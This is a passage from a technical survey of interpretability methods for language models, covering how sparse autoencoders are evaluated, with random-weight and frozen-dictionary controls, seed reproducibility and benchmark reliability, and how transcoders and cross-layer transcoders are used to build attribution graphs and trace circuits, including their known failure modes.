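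Actual spending can be much higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents from dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, including $45 for scoring. At 9.3 cents per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 would cost about $1,500. To estimate only a dictionary's average interpretability, one can score a random sample instead. Scoring 200 latents by detection with Llama 70B costs just over a dollar.

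### Dictionaries for models with random weights

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so its latents can't reflect learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used such models as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained TopK dictionaries with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 64 on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of several randomised versions of each model. One version was the model before its first training step. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embedding and output tables.

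In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred, so the model's input carried no information about the text.

For each dictionary, Heap and colleagues labelled 100 random latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while those for the control with meaningless input were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and randomised models. The gap in label scores was wider in the smallest models, including Pythia-70M. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that a shuffled one-layer model gave less interpretable latents than the trained one. Label scores may therefore be somewhat more informative for very small models, but a randomised control is still needed to check whether they are.

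Heap and colleagues suggest why a random network might pass the test. Text may enter the network as a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W then gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse strengths. A dictionary can recover these strengths, and the labels will fit, even though all the structure came from the input. In toy experiments, a random MLP sublayer even made unstructured input easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

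Trained and randomised models do differ in how complex their latents are. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads across more of them. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. A latent for one particular word is easy to label, and a random network can produce one because the same word always enters as the same vector. An average label score weights such a latent the same as one for an abstract topic.

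### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the dictionary. They trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens while restricting part of it. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder rows did. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move, but only as long as their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

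The results below are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy is the share of texts classified correctly using the single best latent. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test of whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
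|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't be used to confirm that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

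That conclusion holds for high scores on their own, but the soft-frozen dictionary is far less random than its name implies. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen latent substantially towards a feature. The latent's encoder, which determines when it is active and so what label it gets, is unconstrained.

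The frozen encoder is the stricter control for labels, because training can adjust each latent's threshold but not the direction it responds to. Only about 30% of its latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Some of those labels were for fairly abstract concepts, so one good label is weak evidence that a latent reflects the model. But the dictionary as a whole did much worse than the trained one.

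The remaining evidence also depends on which measure is used. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with restricted ones in 30 cases from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained dictionary had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, higher probing accuracy in 21 and a higher editing score in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the tests could easily miss a real difference, so the other cases don't show that the dictionaries were equally good.

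### Two seeds, two dictionaries

If a model has a definite set of features and training finds them, a second run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP sublayer in Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

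The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two dictionaries using the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They made one pairing from the encoder rows and another from the decoder columns, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

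On average, latents that appeared in more of the dictionaries had better label scores, but some of the unmatched latents also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had an average similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

Agreement was lower in wider dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and higher after longer training. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, it was 30%. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. The move away from L1 thus improved reconstruction but made dictionaries less reproducible.

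The amount of training data strongly affects which latents a dictionary learns, even though it has little effect on reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. More data makes two dictionaries more alike only if the training objective has a single best solution and the optimiser gets close to it, and neither condition is certain to hold.

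*Diminishing Returns of Data* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that allows a more favourable reading of the disagreement. In that work, the latents that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction and lay in small subspaces that did reappear. Two dictionaries could then describe the same region of activation space with different axes. This would make the region, but not the individual latents that people label, a property of the model.

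Some of the instability comes from the training method and can be reduced. The constraint from Brzozowski and Chung, which ties each encoder row to its decoder column, made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

### SAEBench and its reliability

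Researchers usually compare a new kind of dictionary with older ones on SAEBench, a set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues. It covers reconstruction, absorption, how well latents match known concepts, and whether changing latents has the intended effect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much the scores can be trusted.

He first ran each test five times on one dictionary with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed, so any variation was noise from the test itself. He then used the standard deviation of each test's scores, s, to calculate the smallest reliable difference between two single runs at 95% confidence, which is about 3.93 × s.

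| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Accuracy at classifying texts, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated labels | How well labels predict activity | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
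| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents for an irrelevant attribute corrects a biased classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | Whether removing latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the trained dictionary scored 0.03 higher in probing accuracy than the frozen decoder. That is below the 0.035 threshold for distinguishing two single runs of the same test, although their comparison is somewhat more precise because it averages over three seeds.

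Chanin also followed scores during training, because a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores for both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on. Taken at face value, this means training makes a dictionary worse. He advises against using either test.

The remaining tests could distinguish very different dictionaries but were less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary, which differed only in the number of nested groups, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could separate differences between the variants from random variation with any confidence: the four reconstruction measures, two versions of sae-probes and the main RAVEL score. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Improvements are often reported for similarly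 small design changes, but a single training run can't establish them.

### Data with known features

All these tests are indirect. Artificial activations allow a direct test, because researchers choose the features and can count how many a dictionary recovers. Korznikov and colleagues built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of dictionary all reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

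This test is harsh because the features interfere heavily. With so many random directions in 100 dimensions, each typically has a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4 with its closest neighbour. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a larger and more realistic version, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a typical closest-neighbour similarity of 0.15. Many of the features form trees of parents and children, some tend to occur together, and a few are far more common than the rest.

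Their standard test trains a dictionary with fewer latents (4,096) than there are true features, because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. It takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip. One score pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Another checks whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is present.

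No design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered features best despite reconstructing activations relatively poorly. A design called matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, reconstructed activations well by exploiting the overlap between directions, but without finding the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its activations are constructed as sums of feature directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will succeed on one, since real activations may not have this form.

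The rankings also depend on details of the set-up. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and a slightly different recovery score, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. A design may also do well on synthetic data simply because it suits the way the data was made. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained dictionaries on the same artificial data in two coordinate systems, one of which stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. Recovery was better when the dictionaries were trained in the system used to generate the features. The scores were 0.84 against 0.50 for features generated in the unstretched system, and 0.84 against 0.48 for features generated in the stretched one.

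### Testing latents by changing them

A label describes when a latent is active, but it doesn't establish that the model uses what the latent represents. Even a random network can produce latents that fit their labels. To test use, researchers change a latent's value and observe how the output changes. The result depends on the later layers' weights, so it provides information about the model that comparing labels with text can't. Such tests also limit the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because a transformer with random weights doesn't predict text and so has no sensible behaviour for an intervention to change predictably.

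Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into a score. They change a latent while the model writes and give the resulting text to a scorer. The score is how much the change raises the probability that the scorer assigns to the latent's label. They compare only interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough push in any direction can make the output repetitive and easy to describe. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, latents from a trained dictionary scored clearly higher than those from a randomly initialised one.

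This test also finds latents that ordinary labelling misses. One latent made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description, and the latent's detection score was only 0.6. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. A latent may therefore get a poor label because the explainer used the text that activates it, when the latent's pattern is in how it changes the model's output.

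RAVEL is also a causal test, but it often failed to separate trained dictionaries from restricted ones. To edit "Paris is in France", the test copies some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving everything else, so an edit with no effect gets about 0.5, which is part of the reason the dictionaries were hard to separate. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues found scores between 0.49 and 0.51 for every dictionary, trained or not, which suggests that none of them could change much there. At layer 12, the trained dictionary scored 0.72, the frozen encoder 0.64 and the frozen decoder 0.55. Only the soft-frozen dictionary, whose directions had been partly learned, matched the trained one.

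RAVEL also trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, so a high score shows that some combination of the tens of thousands of latents works, but not that any one latent means what its label says. To test a label, researchers must choose the latent and predict its effect beforehand, then compare the result with that of an equally strong change along a random direction. Chanin and colleagues came close to this standard in their absorption study, where they predicted and then confirmed which component of the "short" latent affected spelling.

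## Transcoders and the tracing of circuits

Changing a latent can show that it affects the model's output, but it doesn't show the steps in between. A circuit describes those steps by identifying the few parts of the model that produce a particular behaviour and the connections between them. To build a circuit out of latents, researchers need to know how the latents at one layer activate those at a later layer. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this because of the MLP sublayers between the two layers.

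### From autoencoder to transcoder

One autoencoder trained on the input of an MLP sublayer and another trained on its output describe what the model represents before and after the sublayer. In GPT-2 small, there are 3,072 neurons between the input and output, and a typical input latent affects many of them. Because each neuron applies a nonlinear function, the effect of one latent depends on which others are active.

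A single number can't always describe how strongly a latent is connected to a neuron, because the latent's effect can depend on other latents. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the values of two latents in the input. When p = 1 and q = 0, the neuron outputs 0, and setting p to 0 changes nothing. When both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and setting p to 0 reduces the output to 0.

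Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this latent causes a later latent to activate, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later latent sometimes stays off when a Polish surname is present. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer, but it no longer describes any particular input.

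Their solution is to replace the sublayer with a transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder encodes and decodes in the same way as a sparse autoencoder, but its output, TC(x), has a different target:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Here x is the input of the MLP sublayer, MLP(x) is that sublayer's output, and f(x) is the vector of latent values. The transcoder is also an MLP sublayer, but it is much wider than the original and few of its units are active on any token. Later transcoders, like later autoencoders, use TopK or JumpReLU instead of the L1 penalty.

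A transcoder still has to reproduce the nonlinear behaviour. In the example, it could use one latent for p and q occurring together, with an encoder row that responds to both and an offset that keeps the latent off when only one is present. A reader then has to understand a few active latents, each with its own threshold, instead of thousands of neurons.

### Comparisons with autoencoders

Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP sublayer. With 32 latents active, a small change in the input can move the output in at most 32 directions, while the real sublayer can respond in many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path from input to output to make up for this:

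TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

In this skip transcoder, W_skip is an n × n matrix that handles the nearly linear part of the sublayer's behaviour, so the latents only have to account for the rest. But W_skip has no sparsity constraint, so it can perform part of the computation without any latent describing it.

The table compares skip transcoders with autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same MLP sublayers, all with 32 active latents per token. The label score is the percentage of correct answers in fuzzing, the test of whether a label picks out the right tokens. The last two columns show how much the model's prediction loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the sublayer's.

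| Model | Latents | Label score, autoencoder | Label score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, autoencoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. The results for plain transcoders were less consistent. On Pythia-160M, their labels scored nearly as well as those of skip transcoders, but they raised the loss by 1.23% with 32 active latents and 1.46% with 64, compared with 1.10% and 0.79% for the autoencoders. More active latents should make the increase smaller, so the 1.46% may come from a poor training run.

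Dunefsky and colleagues found plain transcoders at least as faithful as autoencoders at equal sparsity on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for an image-generating model, with transcoders matching or modestly outperforming autoencoders.

The transcoder's advantage in interpretability may be smaller than the label scores suggest. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among these interpretable latents, 16 of the autoencoder's and 6 of the transcoder's seemed to respond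 to a single token regardless of context, which is a clearer difference.

Their autoencoder was trained on the sublayer's input, so both encoders received the same vectors. Paulo and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the sublayer's output, so part of the gap in their label scores may come from which vectors the encoder receives, and not from what the dictionary learns to predict. On two other tests, text classification and absorption, they found little difference between the two kinds of dictionary.

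Researchers can also train an autoencoder on any activation, including the residual stream, while a transcoder needs a component with an input and an output. The main reason to prefer transcoders is that they make the connections between latents easy to calculate.

### The connection between two latents

When a latent in a transcoder is active, it adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its value, to the residual stream. A latent in a later layer multiplies the stream by its encoder row. The first latent, the source, therefore contributes the following amount to the pre-activation of the second, the target:

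contribution = source value × (source decoder vector · target encoder row)

In an example with a stream of three numbers, the source has a value of 2.0 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the target has the encoder row (0.5, 1.0, −0.3). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1.1, so the source contributes 2.0 × 1.1 = 2.2. On another text, where the source has a value of 0.5, it contributes 0.55. The dot product is 1.1 on every text because it depends only on the trained weights.

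The contributions add up to the target's pre-activation, but the activation threshold can make the effect of removing one nonlinear. If the source contributes 2.2, the token's embedding 0.6 and everything else −0.3, the total is 2.5. This is above a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, so the target's activation is 2.5. Removing the source would leave 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop to zero, a fall of 2.5 rather than 2.2.

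The same calculation works for the embedding table. Multiplying a latent's encoder row by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of scores, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. The tokens with the highest scores are those that would activate the latent most directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, most of them Polish.

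"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tested the method by trying to work out what latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small respond to without looking at any text. The researchers could compute which latents were active on a passage and how they were connected, but could not see the tokens. For one latent, they started from a token on which it was strongly active and traced the largest contributions to its activation backwards. At that token, the contributions came from first-layer latents whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. The previous token contributed through a latent for years such as 1973, the one before that through a latent for surnames, and an earlier token through a latent for an opening parenthesis.

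Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. The hidden text included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is stronger evidence than a label written after reading examples, because the researchers made the prediction before they could check it. However, first-layer latents often stand for single tokens, so this procedure is close to reading the text. For six other latents, they therefore also did not allow themselves to use the first-layer latents active on a given passage.

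### The "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Michael Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to a few parts of the model, including the MLP sublayer in layer 10, which they studied neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with a transcoder in place of that sublayer.

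They used 100 prompts, one for each pair of final digits in the first year. The layer-10 latents that varied most across these prompts received their input through one attention head in layer 9, as the earlier work had found. The strongest connections through this head, calculated from the weights alone, led back to latents for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. Each of the three most variable latents responded to a certain range of years and made the years after that range more likely.

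To compare latents with neurons, the researchers ranked both by how much they varied across the prompts, kept only the top k, and set the rest to zero. For k below 24, the latents preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance because it raised the probability of all years equally. Removing it restored the latents' advantage. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original sublayer, so the circuit is a compact approximation of what the model does.

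A different dictionary gives a somewhat different circuit. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the same behaviour by the company Goodfire, which used cross-layer transcoders. Some of the latents it found were active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, the number in the prompt. Another made even numbers more likely after an odd one, which does not help with this task. Goodfire's researchers noted that their account differed from the original one by Hanna and colleagues, especially in how narrow some of the latents were. Sparse training encourages narrow latents, so this difference may reflect the dictionary more than GPT-2.

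### Cross-layer transcoders

With one transcoder per layer, the same information often appears as a long chain of similar latents. One reason is that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so a layer has to amplify information from earlier layers to keep it from being drowned out. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gave a path of seven steps in which every latent represented Copenhagen.

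A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain with a single latent. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is the sum of what all latents up to that layer write there:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec(1→ℓ) f_1 + W_dec(2→ℓ) f_2 + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

Here f_1 holds the values of the latents that read at layer 1, and W_dec(1→ℓ) holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. All layers train together, and the loss adds up their squared errors and a sparsity penalty. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12.

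The contribution of one latent to another follows the earlier formula, except that the source latent may have written to the residual stream at several layers before the target reads it. The dot product therefore uses the sum of the source's decoder vectors for every layer from its own up to the one before the target's. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the chain with latents that read at layer 1.

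### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps, which work with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders.

The first step is to replace every MLP sublayer with the transcoder's reconstruction. The result, called a replacement model, can run on its own, but its predictions drift from the original model's because small errors in one layer change the input to the next.

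Next, they freeze the parts of the model that are still nonlinear. An attention head computes a pattern of weights that determines how much it copies from each earlier token. Normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on the stream's length. They record the patterns and divisors from the original model's run on the prompt and treat them as constants. If a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.5, the contribution of a latent at that token passes through the head's fixed matrix and is halved.

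They then add an error term to the reconstruction at every layer and token. If the real sublayer outputs (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder reconstructs (2.6, 1.2), the error term is (0.4, −0.2). The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the latents are right, because the error terms would produce it even for a useless transcoder.

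The fourth step is to compute the edges. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each edge is one node's contribution to another, computed as in the worked example and summed over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges that lead into a node. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what causes them.

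Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. Pruning first takes the absolute values of the edge weights and scales them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

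The same quantities can be used to measure how much of the prediction the graph explains. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one latent and 30% from an error term, and the latent gets 60% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 40% from another error term. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the tokens rather than from error terms, which is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, here 0.7 and 0.6, with more weight given to influential nodes. It is usually much higher than the replacement score because these shares are averaged rather than multiplied along a path.

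The library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes, prunes and displays these graphs, and lets users change latents and rerun the model. It requires an existing set of transcoders and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU by keeping the decoders on disk until they are used. Users can also run it on small models in Google Colab or, without writing code, on the website Neuronpedia. Another library, *CLT-Forge* (2026), supports both training CLTs and tracing circuits with them.

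One graph for Gemma 2 2B traces the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas become active first, followed by latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model partly works out the answer in two steps and partly recalls it directly.

### Results on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on a small 18-layer research model at Anthropic, training CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents in total. The largest had an L0 of 88 and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLP sublayers, with no error terms and no frozen attention, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

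The prompts were harder than average text because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on easy tokens. Still, a dictionary that reconstructs nearly 90% of the activity can change half of these predictions once its errors pass through the whole model. A graph based on the corrected model has to include the missing activity as error terms.

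CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on next-token agreement and on every measure of dictionary quality the group used. The two differed most in their graphs. For one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For another, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, though completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

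Path length alone could explain most of that gap. If 80% of the influence at each step avoids error terms, the share that avoids them over 2.3 steps is 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. With 78% and 3.7 steps, it is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT scored better mainly because its paths were shorter, not because it explained each step better. Whether that is a real improvement depends on whether the model itself computes its output in as few steps.

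Other groups have confirmed the ranking but found smaller differences. Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters. At equal sparsity, CLTs had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but not dramatically so. Adding skip connections to the per-layer transcoders reduced their reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, possibly because the linear path passes errors from earlier layers to later ones.

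Replacement scores are only comparable at similar sparsity. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of making a CLT sparse on the larger Qwen3-8B. Averaged over 100 prompts, replacement scores were between 0.58 and 0.62, and completeness was about 0.9 for all four. The JumpReLU version had the second-highest replacement score despite reconstructing activations worst, probably because it used 452 active latents per token, compared with 360 for the best one.

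Pruning makes the graphs readable at a moderate cost. With the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges, while completeness falls by about 20%. The effect of different settings on the graph for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym, was as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
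| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are too many to explain clearly, so researchers group latents with similar roles by hand. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three latents responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. Their diagram shows three paths to "DAG", one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote the word's first letter. The team found no automatic grouping method that worked well enough, so each diagram also depends on the researcher's judgement.

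### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model found it through a head that attended to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question without explaining how the model identified B as correct. The researchers call their graphs essentially useless for prompts like these.

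Error terms can hide just as much. When the group gave Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the group could not trace where the model's refusal came from. A dictionary is likely to reconstruct activations worst on unusual text, where an explanation may be most needed.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for declining to answer are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about a famous person wouldn't show the suppressed latents unless the researcher knew to add them.

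Another limit is that each graph describes a single prompt. The dot products between latents are the same for all prompts, which was the main attraction of transcoders for Dunefsky and colleagues, but these dot products are hard to use on their own. Nearly every pair of latents has a nonzero dot product, including many pairs that are never active together, and those connections have no effect on what the model does. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest positive connections joined latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often both latents are active together removes many of these, but the result then depends on the data as well as the model's weights.

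### When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step

The most serious objection to CLTs is that they can give the right output through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built network, so the true circuit is known. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true.

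It does this in two steps. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if exactly one of a and b is true, and either g or h is 1 if exactly one of c and d is true. The second layer combines them as ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both conditions hold.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents was active on any input. First-layer latents responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's circuit therefore has two parallel one-step paths, one from the inputs to the intermediate results and one from the inputs to the answer, whereas in the real network the answer depends on the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders trained on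 the same network recovered both steps.

This matters because someone relying on a shortcut that matches the network on every training input can still make wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Such a shortcut can be built by hand. The sum a − b + c − d is 4 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and at most 2 on the other 15 inputs, so a latent with this sum as its pre-activation and a threshold of 3.5 is active on exactly one input. Four latents of this kind, one for each input where the answer is true, form a shortcut that agrees with the network on all 16 training inputs. But if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the network outputs 1, while none of the four latents reaches its threshold, so the shortcut outputs 0.

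The sparsity penalty favours this behaviour. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, a latent's penalty grows with its value times the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. Two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a combined length of 2, while a single latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a length of √2, or about 1.41. If an early latent is already active, using it to write a later layer's result therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a second latent. With TopK, the extra decoder vectors add nothing, because only the number of active latents is limited.

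It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. As the explanation predicts, a CLT for GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in many later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B were less imbalanced. Their best one used the most latents in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, although it also used more in the first few layers than the difficulty of reconstructing them would suggest.

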